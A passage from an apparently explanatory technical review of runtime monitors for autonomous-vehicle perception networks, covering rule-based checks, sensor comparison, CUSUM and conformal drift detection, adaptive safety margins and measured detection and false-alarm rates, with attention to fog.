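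Another of their rules closely resembles the pedestrian example. If an object detected with high confidence disappears while it is away from the edge of the image, another object's box must overlap it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this rule to check KITTI's own labels and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of 21 recordings. This is good evidence that written rules can find mistakes in data that people have already checked, but it doesn't show how often the rules would catch a network's failures on the road.

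### Rules that change after training

A monitor that estimates distances or speeds from images makes its own errors, and correcting for them usually limits the monitor to one rule. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that can check new rules without retraining.

Researchers have compared two monitors that use a neural network to estimate seven safety quantities, such as the clearance in front of the vehicle. The "rolling" monitor estimates the current values and stores them. The "semantic" monitor directly estimates the lowest and highest value of each quantity over five past time windows, for 70 numbers in all (7 × 2 × 5). Either monitor can evaluate a new rule by taking minimums and maximums of its numbers.

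To allow for errors, the researchers run the network on calibration episodes with known answers and measure how far it overestimates safety. They then reduce the network's safety estimate by a margin large enough to cover 90% of those cases. If the result is at least zero, the monitor certifies that moment as safe. Otherwise it reports "uncertain".

The table gives results for the rule that the front clearance was sufficient throughout the window. The rule actually held in almost every case, so a perfect monitor would certify 100% of cases.

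| Test | Window | Rolling: margin | Rolling: certified | Semantic: margin | Semantic: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossroad | 1 step | 0.21 | 98.6% | 0.33 | 98.9% |
| Simulated crossroad | 16 steps | 2.25 | 60.0% | 0.56 | 87.4% |
| Waymo recordings | 1 step | 0.91 | 98.1% | 0.81 | 98.1% |
| Waymo recordings | 16 steps | 2.94 | 74.4% | 1.91 | 85.5% |

The rolling monitor needs a larger margin over long windows because the margin has to cover the worst of many separate errors. The semantic monitor instead makes one estimate for the whole window.

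The 90% guarantee allows errors in 10% of all cases and doesn't prevent them from falling on the dangerous ones. One Waymo rule was actually broken about 4% of the time, and the semantic monitor certified 31.9% of those unsafe moments as safe, while the rolling monitor certified 10.4%. Both results are compatible with the guarantee. Hoxha and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which the margin has to cover every moment of an episode. It certified no unsafe moments, but it reduced the share of all moments that the semantic monitor certified under that rule from 85.0% to 52.0%.

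The tests also provide little evidence about bad weather. The Waymo images were small bird's-eye drawings of recorded traffic, not camera images. The crossroad images, also seen from above, included artificial fog, but the main results don't separate it from the other disturbances. The guarantee applies only if new episodes resemble the calibration episodes, so it doesn't cover fog that the calibration did not include.

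*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* applies temporal operators to distances in a network's feature space instead of to named quantities. Its experiments used object-handling robots, not cars.

### Comparing sensors and vehicles

A rule can also require two sensors to agree. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) requires a vehicle to detect every object in a safety zone consistently with at least two sources of sensor data. A monitor calculates the zone from the vehicle's speed, steering angle and size. It discards detections that are outside the zone or too old to compare, then matches the camera's objects with the lidar's by class, distance, width and height. If any object has no match, the monitor returns the verdict "inconsistent".

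The monitor was tested on a stationary, one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. When only the lidar camera detected a wooden pedestrian inside the zone, the monitor correctly reported an inconsistency. It reported consistency when the pedestrian stood outside the zone, and when both sensors detected a traffic light inside it. These tests show that the logic works, but not how the monitor would perform in traffic or fog.

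The two sources were not very independent either. Both used a YOLO Nano object detector and took their distances from the lidar camera. An error in those distances would affect both lists equally, so the lists would still match.

Radar is the more promising sensor to pair with a camera in fog, because fog barely weakens the radar signal. If the radar detects something moving 40 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing there, that is a reason for the car to slow down. But the disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The camera may have missed a person, or the radar may have picked up a reflection from a metal fence.

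Other vehicles can have a better view, since fog hides a pedestrian much less from a nearby car than from a distant one. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* that cars and roadside sensors share their detections through standard radio messages. Pedestrians could also share their location through their phones. A monitor would merge these reports into a common model of the scene and compare each car's detections with it to find missed and ghost objects.

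This was only a concept when it was published in 2024, with a simulation planned. Delay is one open problem. A car driving at 50 km/h moves 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the monitor may match an old report to the wrong object. Running the monitor on roadside computers would keep it independent of the car's own computers, but would add delay and limit it to the data the car transmits. Each message also includes the sender's confidence in its detections. If a car doesn't lower that confidence in fog, the merged model will give its detections too much weight.

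### When every sensor misses the pedestrian

All the rules about objects need at least one detection. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects. Aslam and colleagues' monitor counts two empty lists as consistent. If neither the camera nor the lidar ever detects a pedestrian, no track vanishes and the sensors don't disagree, so the verdict is the same as on an empty road.

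Extra sensors reduce this risk only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose that in some fog the camera misses 20% of pedestrians and the lidar misses 10%. If the misses are unrelated, 2% of pedestrians go undetected by both sensors. If the same dark coats and dense patches of fog cause both to miss, the figure could be as high as 10%, and the consistency check would catch none of those cases. Connected cars running the same software in the same fog bank have the same problem.

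Some rules reveal missed detections after the fact. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules requires an oncoming car in the current frame to have been present, farther away, in the previous one. Checking a lidar recording against this rule revealed a car that had no lidar points on it until it was close. Such a rule is useful for finding weaknesses in recorded drives, but on the road it raises an alarm only after the vehicle's perception system has detected the object.

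Rules about conditions still work when the network misses a pedestrian, because the car can measure dense fog without detecting anyone in it. They would require the car to slow down or stop even if the road looked empty. But if the network missed a pedestrian in a dark coat on a misty evening that the operational design domain (ODD) allows, no written rule would raise an alarm, though an activation monitor might still flag the image as unfamiliar.

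## How can lasting drift be told apart from chance?

A monitor can separate lasting drift from chance by adding up weak evidence from many images before it raises an alarm. This makes false alarms much rarer but delays detection. In the example below, a car on a motorway drives about 630 metres into fog before the monitor raises an alarm. The approach suits dusk, a slowly soiling lens or a first winter in a new region better than a sudden fog bank.

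### From one odd frame to a running total

A single-frame monitor scores how unfamiliar each image is, and some ordinary images get high scores by chance. If 5% of clear-weather images score above the alarm threshold, a monitor checking ten frames per second raises a false alarm about every two seconds.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor slower to detect drift. Suppose the monitor produces one independent score per second, and the scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in clear weather or 1 in fog. If the alarm sounds whenever a score exceeds 4.03, false alarms in clear weather occur once every ten hours on average. But in fog, the car would drive for almost 14 minutes on average before the first alarm.

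The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses all the scores instead of waiting for an extreme one:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(g(z_t) / f(z_t))), with S_0 = 0

Here f is the score's probability density in clear weather and g is its density in fog. The logarithm of g/f is positive when the score is more likely in fog. In this example it equals z²/2 − (z − 1)²/2 = z − 0.5, so the total tends to fall by 0.5 per second in clear weather and rise by 0.5 per second in fog. The total never drops below zero, so a long clear drive doesn't build up a deficit that delays a later alarm.

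A single odd score affects the total only briefly. If the total starts at zero, a score of 2.4 raises it to 1.9, and ordinary scores of −0.6, −0.1 and 0.1 then bring it back to zero. Successive scores of 1.3, 0.4, 1.9, 0.9 and 1.6 then raise it to 3.6, although none of them is as high as 2.4.

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold h. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), which applies CUSUM to radio networks, proves that the mean time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold. In this example the mean time is at least e^h seconds, so h = ln(36,000), or about 10.5, gives at least 36,000 seconds, or ten hours. In fog the total takes about 10.5 / 0.5 = 21 seconds to reach the threshold, and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 630 metres in that time.

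The bound is cautious, since a standard approximation gives an actual mean time to a false alarm of about 64 hours. A threshold of 8.6 would still give about ten hours, with a delay of 18 seconds. The strength of the change affects the delay more than the threshold does. If dense fog raised the mean score to 3, the alarm would come within about five seconds, while thin fog that raised it to only 0.5 would take more than two minutes to detect.

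A delay of 21 seconds matters little at dusk, when the light fades over an hour. But in a fog bank the car may have to brake much sooner than that, so it also needs a check that reacts within a few frames, even if that check raises more false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the pattern of scores in normal driving is known. The wireless study had more false alarms than intended when the calibration period was short. Normal driving also varies. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) monitored the errors of networks that predict where other road users will go. The errors switched between a low and a high level, with 6% to 42% of them at the high level, depending on the dataset and network. A single baseline for city streets and motorways can therefore cause false alarms in one and slow detection in the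 other.

Guo and Su's version of CUSUM keeps a separate baseline for each level. In simulated runs where each level tended to persist, it detected a change after 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 for ordinary CUSUM. Its mean time to a false alarm was also longer, at 2,200 steps compared with about 1,200. The changes were small, deliberately harmful alterations to recorded movements, not bad weather. The study's false-alarm figures are hard to interpret, because in another comparison it reports a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, which by its definition means one false alarm every 29 steps.

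### Conformal martingales

CUSUM needs a model of the scores in both clear weather and fog, but a conformal test martingale needs only a set of calibration images from normal conditions. For each new image, the monitor calculates a p-value, which is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange as the new one. If conditions have not changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

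The method works like a series of bets that the p-values will be small. The stake starts at 1, and one common rule multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each image. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56. Under normal conditions the average factor is exactly 1, so the stake does not grow on average. Three images in a row with p = 0.01 turn a stake of 1 into 125.

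Ville's inequality, which *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces to 1939, limits how often luck alone can produce such a gain. If M_t is the stake after t images, then under normal conditions:

P(M_t ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the alarm is set at c = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the car drives. CUSUM's guarantee is weaker, because it limits only the average frequency of false alarms.

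The drawback is that detection can take longer after a longer normal period. Although the average factor is 1, most sequences of normal images shrink the stake. After 100 normal images, it is typically around four billionths, and it then takes 12 images with p = 0.01 to get back to 1. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a detector that largely avoids this problem. On synthetic data, its delay grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the normal period became 2.7 times longer. Restarting the bets regularly, as CUSUM does with its total, also helps, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee.

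The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that any order of the images is equally likely. Video frames violate this assumption even in good weather. Suppose a car waits at a red light behind an unusual lorry, and only 5% of calibration images are as strange as this view. The monitor treats each frame of the same scene as new evidence and multiplies the stake by 2.24, so the stake passes 100 after six frames, or 0.6 seconds.

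CUSUM has the same weakness if its scores are correlated. If the correlation between scores from neighbouring frames is 0.9 and decays exponentially with time, ten frames per second provide about as much evidence as one independent score every two seconds. Sampling frames less often reduces the correlation, but even frames many seconds apart can be correlated, because a car can spend minutes in a tunnel or behind the same lorry.

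### Delays and false alarms in vehicle tests

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested martingales on a simulated car braking for a stopped vehicle. A network trained on scenes with rain levels of 0 to 20, on the simulator's scale of 100, estimated the distance to the vehicle from camera images. In 92 of the 200 test runs, the rain rose past 20 during the approach. In one of these, the distance error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

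One version of the monitor made several reconstructions of each frame with an autoencoder, combined their p-values in a martingale, and applied CUSUM to the martingale's logarithm. It detected every change, on average 17.6 to 19.8 frames after the rain level passed 20. At 20 frames per second, that is about one second, or 25 metres at the car's initial speed. It raised false alarms in either none or two of the 108 runs with familiar rain, depending on the settings.

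These results are weak evidence about false alarms on real roads. If each run lasted about seven seconds, like the one described in detail, the 108 runs add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 14 per hour at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also chose the thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay. Another version of the monitor was about as fast. It used a sliding window of 5 to 20 frames because the correlation between frames would otherwise make the martingale grow even in familiar conditions.

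In a more recent test, described in *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) mounted a camera on a real off-road robot and recorded 142 hazards at five sites that the monitor had not seen in training. A network scored the risk twice per second, and CUSUM accumulated the scores. An alarm counted as a detection if it came after the point where video reviewers judged it unsafe to continue, but before the human operator took over. The table compares ways of turning the same risk scores into alarms, each with a target of ten false alarms per hour.

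| Decision rule | Hazards detected, of 142 | False alarms per hour at the five sites |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 85 | 7.3–12.9 |
| Single-frame threshold | 53 | 0–17.8 |
| Weighted moving average | 37 | 5.7–15.9 |
| Sum over four seconds | 26 | 5.7–14.7 |
| Conformal martingale | 16 | 2.4–19.6 |

CUSUM's median delay was 3.7 seconds for the hazards it detected. It did better than the single-frame threshold because the risk often rose only slightly but stayed elevated for several seconds. The comparison probably favours CUSUM somewhat, since the researchers designed the risk score to work with it.

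The hazards were slopes, banks and bushes, so the test doesn't show how fast CUSUM would detect fog. Ten false alarms per hour would be far too many for a car that stopped at each one. The results varied between sites because the researchers set each threshold from two minutes of normal driving, in which a rate of ten per hour produces only a third of a false alarm on average.

### Safety margins that adapt to errors

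Conformal methods can also set a safety margin around a prediction, but a margin fixed before release may be too small in new conditions. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used clear daytime images to set an object detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for night images restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

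Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin during operation:

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the target error rate and γ controls how fast δ_t adjusts. The value e_t is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the last margin and 0 if it fell inside. A smaller δ_t means a wider margin. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers δ_t by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore offset one error, which keeps the long-run error rate at 10%.

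The guarantee holds without any assumption about exchangeability or the weather. After T steps, the observed error rate differs from δ by at most (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (Tγ). With these settings and a starting value of δ₁ = 0.1, this bound is 181/T. At ten updates per second, the error rate is certain to be between 4% and 16% after five minutes, and between 9% and 11% after half an hour. These are averages over the whole run, so the error rate during a short patch of fog can still be much higher.

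In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used the method to predict collisions between two simulated cars up to five steps ahead. When five of one car's 21 lidar rays were missing, the adaptive margin gave a recall of 56%, the same as a fixed conformal margin. A method can therefore have the correct error rate on average and still miss many collisions. Retraining the predictor on cases with large errors raised recall to 94% but lowered precision from 92% to 76%. With five other vehicles on a race track, the retrained version had a recall of 98% and a precision of 59%, so about four in ten alarms were false.

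The update rule needs to know whether each prediction was right. Lin and colleagues' monitor checks this a few steps later by measuring the car's actual distance from obstacles, which Lin and colleagues assume is measured without error. A perception network has no comparable measurement to reveal that it missed a pedestrian. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 works in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and noted that correct labels are often unavailable during operation, so engineers use changes in the data as a proxy for accuracy.

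Missing labels can move the margin in the wrong direction. If a car never detects a pedestrian in fog and counts the frame as correct, e_t is 0 and the margin shrinks. A later detection can reveal some earlier misses, but the car has no record of pedestrians it never detects.

### Comparing whole sets of images

Slow changes leave time to collect a large set of recent images and compare it with the training set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets by a single number per image, such as brightness or an unfamiliarity score. For each value, it calculates the share of images in each set at or below that value, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared differences over the whole range, so several small differences also count. Hodge and colleagues describe a commercial tool that compresses images with an autoencoder and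 applies both tests to the results.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many features at once. It uses a function k that measures the similarity of two images:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within the training images x and within the recent images y. The last term uses the similarity between the two sets. If the sets have the same distribution, the result is zero apart from sampling error. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the test to study day and night driving images. It averages the p-value over 30 repetitions and treats an average below 0.05 as a significant shift.

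A statistically significant shift may be far too small to matter. With 1,000 images in each set, a shift is significant at the 5% level in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test if the shares of images below some score differ by at least about 0.06. With a million in each, 0.002 is enough, which corresponds to moving the mean of a normally distributed score by only 1/200 of its standard deviation. A manufacturer with that much data should therefore decide in advance how large a shift would affect detection, instead of relying on the p-value alone.

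Repeated testing adds false alarms. A manufacturer that tests 50 regions every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms per week even if nothing changes. Correlation between frames makes this worse, because 10,000 frames from one drive are much weaker evidence than 10,000 from different drives.

### Drift across a fleet

Some drift is too slow or too slight for a single car to detect. Suppose fog normally affects 2% of drives in a region, and the share rises to 3%. If 1,000 cars each report one drive per week, the expected number of foggy drives rises from 20 to 30 per week. A weekly CUSUM adds ln(0.03/0.02) = 0.405 for each foggy drive and ln(0.97/0.98) = −0.010 for each of the others, so after the change the total grows by about 2.2 per week. With a threshold of ln(520), or about 6.3, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 520 weeks, or ten years, and the CUSUM detects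 the change after about three weeks. A single car making ten drives per week would need more than five years to detect it.

The real delay would be longer, because drives on the same foggy morning are not independent. The manufacturer could reduce this problem by counting foggy days in each district instead of foggy drives. It also needs a separate baseline for each season, or every winter would look like drift.

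Comparing cars across the fleet can help identify the cause of a change. A change in many cars in one valley suggests weather, a change in one car wherever it drives suggests a camera fault, and a change in every car with a new software version suggests the update. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) tests a way to tell sensor damage from a change of surroundings in a single vehicle. Its simulations of an aircraft taxiing on a runway used added image noise to represent sensor damage and a different runway to represent new surroundings. They did not include fog, which both degrades the image and changes the scene.

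Hodge and colleagues place both single-input checks and tests for distribution shift in the operating stage of the life cycle, but the two lead to different responses. An unfamiliar input may require an immediate fallback or a warning to a person. After a lasting shift, the developers must return to the system specification and may have to revise the operational design domain (ODD) and the safety case. They will need more training data, will probably have to fully retrain the network, and may have to retrain the monitor too. A shift may be harmless, so the manufacturer should label a sample of the new images and measure the network's errors before deciding what to change.

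Hodge and colleagues also want developers to set measurable detection targets in the specification, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. For a drift monitor, those targets should include the longest acceptable delay for a given size of shift and the shortest acceptable mean time to a false alarm.

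## How often do monitors catch real perception failures?

Monitors scored against actual errors usually either miss many failures or flag a large share of good frames. In an October 2026 test on lidar data, a monitor set to catch 80% of the frames with a missed road user also flagged half of the frames with no missed road user. If failures are rarer in ordinary driving than in such tests, a larger share of alarms will be false on the road.

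### Three questions for a monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check. An ODD monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating in its declared conditions, and an OOD monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor, or error monitor for short, looks for signs that the network's output is wrong. Any monitor that uses the network's activations or outputs counts as an error monitor here, even if its developers called it an OOD detector.

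A network can read an unfamiliar image correctly or a familiar one wrongly. Dario and colleagues measured how often this happens in an aviation experiment, in which a small detector had to find the runway in images of a landing. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic daylight images and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways. The detector failed on 20.2% of the test images, by missing the runway, drawing a false box or placing its box too inaccurately. The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges, and flagged the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.

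| | Detector correct | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image looks familiar | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| Image looks unfamiliar | 15.0% | 4.1% |

The detector was wrong on 21% of the images this monitor classified as unfamiliar and 20% of those it classified as familiar, so the monitor barely helped predict errors. A more sophisticated OOD monitor might do better.

The next table compares the three kinds of monitor, using recall and false-alarm rates calculated from the study's results. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with a permitted approach path, and adding fog or noise doesn't change any of these. The error monitor drew boxes around the activations of correct detections.

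| Monitor | Original images | Dense synthetic fog | Heavy image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | recall 23%, false alarms 20% | – | – |
| OOD | recall 20%, false alarms 19% | recall 96%, false alarms 94% | recall 100%, false alarms 100% |
| Error | recall 20%, false alarms 8% | recall 27%, false alarms 13% | recall 6%, false alarms 46% |

In dense fog, the OOD monitor achieved high recall by flagging 95% of the images, although the detector was still correct on 71%. The error monitor was more selective but missed almost three-quarters of the failures. In heavy noise, it did worse than random alarms. One likely reason is that it has nothing to check when the detector draws no box.

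On the original images, the three monitors together caught 48% of the failures and flagged 39% of the correct images. Dario and colleagues conclude that current monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

### Missed road users in lidar data

Tests on recorded road traffic give more direct evidence about cars. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues trained a network to predict from a lidar detector's activations whether it had missed any object in the frame. Earlier monitors often predicted an average accuracy score, which can be high even when the detector misses several vehicles. The detector's last layer was less useful than its early ones, perhaps because far fewer than 1% of the last layer's activations were above zero.

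In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) counted only misses inside an ellipse that reached 30 metres ahead of the vehicle and 20 metres behind it, because a missed car far behind matters less than a missed pedestrian just ahead. On the KITTI dataset, the version of the monitor with the highest AUROC had a recall of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. On nuScenes, a larger dataset from Boston and Singapore, the best version had a recall of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 47%. The best nuScenes version ignored lidar points outside the ellipse, which raised the AUROC on nuScenes but lowered it on KITTI.

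These monitors use one frame at a time. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) combines four frames covering 1.5 seconds. For each feature in two early layers, TRIM records the mean, spread, maximum and two percentiles of the activations, and a small network turns these numbers into a probability of failure. A failure means the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. This happened in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or about 15%.

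TRIM's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 when the same monitor used a single frame. Its false-alarm rate was 24% at 50% recall, 50% at 80% recall, and 76% at 95% recall. At 80% recall, about 22% of its alarms were correct, compared with 15% for random alarms. The detector's own confidence was even less useful, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence in the frame.

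Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM with other signals rather than relying on it alone for safety. They tested it with one detector on one dataset and did not report separate results for bad weather, so its performance in fog or heavy rain is unknown.

### Alarms from a changed explanation

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) report much better figures for a different kind of alarm. They tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model that uses camera images to plan the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a sentence explaining the plan. They ran it on 1,996 driving scenes, both with clean images and with synthetic noise, fog or altered brightness. The alarm sounds if the explanation for the altered images differs by even one word from the explanation for the clean images. An event counts as unsafe if the planned path differs from the clean-image path by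 more than 5 metres.

| Condition | Unsafe events | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.8% | 78.7% | 81.8% | 4.1% |
| Severe noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 84.9% | 27.1% |
| Darkness | 51.7% | 63.5% | 84.2% | 12.8% |
| Excess brightness | 34.7% | 72.8% | 79.1% | 10.2% |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 81.9% | 3.7% |
| Dense fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 84.1% | 10.2% |

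The alarm became less reliable as the images got worse. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that under severe noise the model falls back on common phrases, so the explanation can stay the same while the path changes.

A car could not use this alarm as tested, because the alarm needs a clean copy of every frame, and a car in fog has only the foggy one. The model also takes 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre graphics card. To avoid needing the clean copy, Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing the explanations for consecutive frames or training a small classifier to predict large changes in the path, but they have not yet tested either idea.

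The word "unsafe" also needs caution, because the study compares the new path with the model's own earlier plan, which may itself be wrong. The 5-metre limit appears to combine the differences at all 64 points along the path, which would make the typical difference at the limit 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres per point. Even under severe noise, the planned path's average distance from the path the car actually took rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres.

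### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

Precision in the table is slightly higher for severe noise than for mild noise, although the alarm misses more unsafe events and raises more false alarms. This is because unsafe events are far more common under severe noise. If p is the share of frames with a failure, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = r·p / (r·p + a·(1 − p))

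Suppose a camera delivers ten frames per second, the network fails on 0.1% of them, and the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In an hour of driving, the network processes 36,000 frames and fails on 36, of which the monitor flags about 29. The monitor also flags 1% of the other 35,964 frames, which is about 360 false alarms, or one every ten seconds. Its precision is therefore 29/(29 + 360), or about 7%.

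This monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% for half of its alarms to be correct. Cheng's robust activation monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.125% on a laboratory race track. If its recall were 80%, 39% of its alarms would be correct.

If fog raised the share of failed frames to 5%, the original monitor's precision would rise from 7% to 81% without any change to the monitor. Precision measured in bad weather therefore can't be applied to ordinary driving. With the recall and false-alarm rate that *Lost in Fog* reports for light fog, precision would drop from 82% to about 2% if only 0.1% of frames were unsafe.

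### From frames to events

Counting single frames can mislead, because a failure often lasts many frames. Suppose the 36 failed frames in the example come from three pedestrians, each of whom the network misses for 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds. The car could ignore isolated alarms by responding only if the monitor flags at least three of the last five frames.

If the monitor's mistakes are independent from frame to frame, this rule reduces false alarms from 360 per hour to fewer than 0.4. It still catches almost every missed pedestrian, so precision rises to about 90%. However, the alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first flagged frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time.

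But neighbouring frames are correlated, so false alarms tend to persist as well. If each mistake lasts 12 frames, the 360 false alarms become 30 false events per hour, and the three-out-of-five rule removes none of them. If the monitor also either catches or misses each pedestrian for all 12 frames, it catches 2.4 of the three on average, and precision is still 7%.

TRIM's results suggest that mistakes persist from frame to frame. Using four frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate at 80% recall only from 53.5% to 50.2%, whereas four independent pieces of evidence should have reduced it much more.

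Counting events can also make a monitor look better than it is. An alarm on the last of the 12 frames would count as a success, although the car would have travelled 15 metres since the failure began. A fair score would count only alarms that leave the car enough time to respond.

### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to detect?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by the network errors they catch, partly because "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. It isn't obvious at which step the photographs became OOD, but anyone with the correct labels can count the classifier's errors.

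Even a perfect OOD detector, simulated by giving it the true source of every image, missed some of the classifier's errors and raised unnecessary alarms. In tests with new classes of object, its median recall for those errors was below 93%, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. Recall was lower for changes such as blur and brightness, and many of the alarms in those tests were for images the classifier had handled correctly.

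The choice of test also changed which monitor looked best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, activation boxes clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unfamiliar images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly argues that if a monitor's purpose is to detect a particular classifier's errors, researchers should test it on those errors.

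Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of these methods are unsuited even to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Some treat an uncertain output as a sign of an unfamiliar input, but a network can be uncertain about a familiar sight, such as a distant figure who might be walking or cycling. Others rely on distance in a network's feature space, which can also be misleading. Larger models and more training data do not remove these errors.

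One argument for OOD detection is that it may give earlier warning. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) argues that detecting a gradual change lets engineers act before it causes a failure. At dusk, for example, an error monitor may have nothing to detect until the network starts to miss people. Error monitors can also fail in the same conditions that cause the errors, as happened in heavy noise in the landing experiment. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the error monitor on the rest.

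The OOD monitor's many false alarms in fog are considered acceptable because foggy images are relatively rare. This argument is weaker for a car that spends the winter in a foggy valley, where a similar monitor might flag nearly every frame of a drive.

The critics seem right about how to evaluate monitors, but that doesn't rule out using OOD detectors. Guérin and colleagues themselves describe error detection as a way of scoring monitors, and a carmaker can score an OOD detector that way. But an average score over all conditions would not be enough. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers test a monitor on every threat the safety analysis identifies, because the monitor's ability to detect errors may vary between threats.

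### Thresholds tuned in known weather

A monitor with a high AUROC can still fail if its alarm threshold is wrong. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for correct outputs and 3 for errors. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a recall of 91%. If new weather lowers every score by 1, as smooth fog can lower an autoencoder's reconstruction error, recall falls to 64%. If it raises every score by 1, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. The AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases, because it depends only on how well the scores separate errors from correct outputs.

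In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much it helps to know the coming threat when choosing a monitor's threshold. They ran 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, including blur, excess brightness and new classes. Thresholds worked best when tuned on ordinary images plus examples of the threat the monitor would later face.

Adding the eight other threats to the tuning images did not solve the problem. Tuning on ordinary images alone worked better, with the threshold chosen to maximize the g-mean, which is the square root of recall × (1 − false-alarm rate). In one example that Dang and colleagues examined, the mixture of threats spread the scores so widely that the threshold was too low or too high, depending on the measure used to choose it.

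A monitor can perform poorly because of the measure used to set its threshold. When Dang and colleagues chose thresholds by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. Precision depends on how common errors are, and some of the tuning sets contained far more errors than correct outputs.

These experiments used small photographs and no fog, but they suggest that a carmaker should tune a fog threshold on recordings of fog rather than on a mixture of other disturbances. Adjusting a threshold automatically is also risky. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) adapts an object detector's confidence threshold to image quality. This helped with noise and blur, but in fog the adapted threshold was too low, and the extra false detections outweighed the additional objects found.

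The best threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. *RESCUE* (2026) tested whether acting on alarms improved the results of vision-language-action models. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test setting, the monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on detection and timing. The study did not establish for any of the 15 that acting on the alarms was better than never intervening. Five did better than random alarms at the same rate, but so did a decoy monitor whose signal the researchers had inverted.

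## What should the car do after an alarm, and how quickly?

In most cases the car should start slowing down at once, without waiting for the driver to take over. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that starts braking one second after it enters fog stops within 142.5 metres. If it leaves the braking to a driver with an average takeover time, it needs about 227 metres to stop, more than twice as far as anyone can see in moderate fog.

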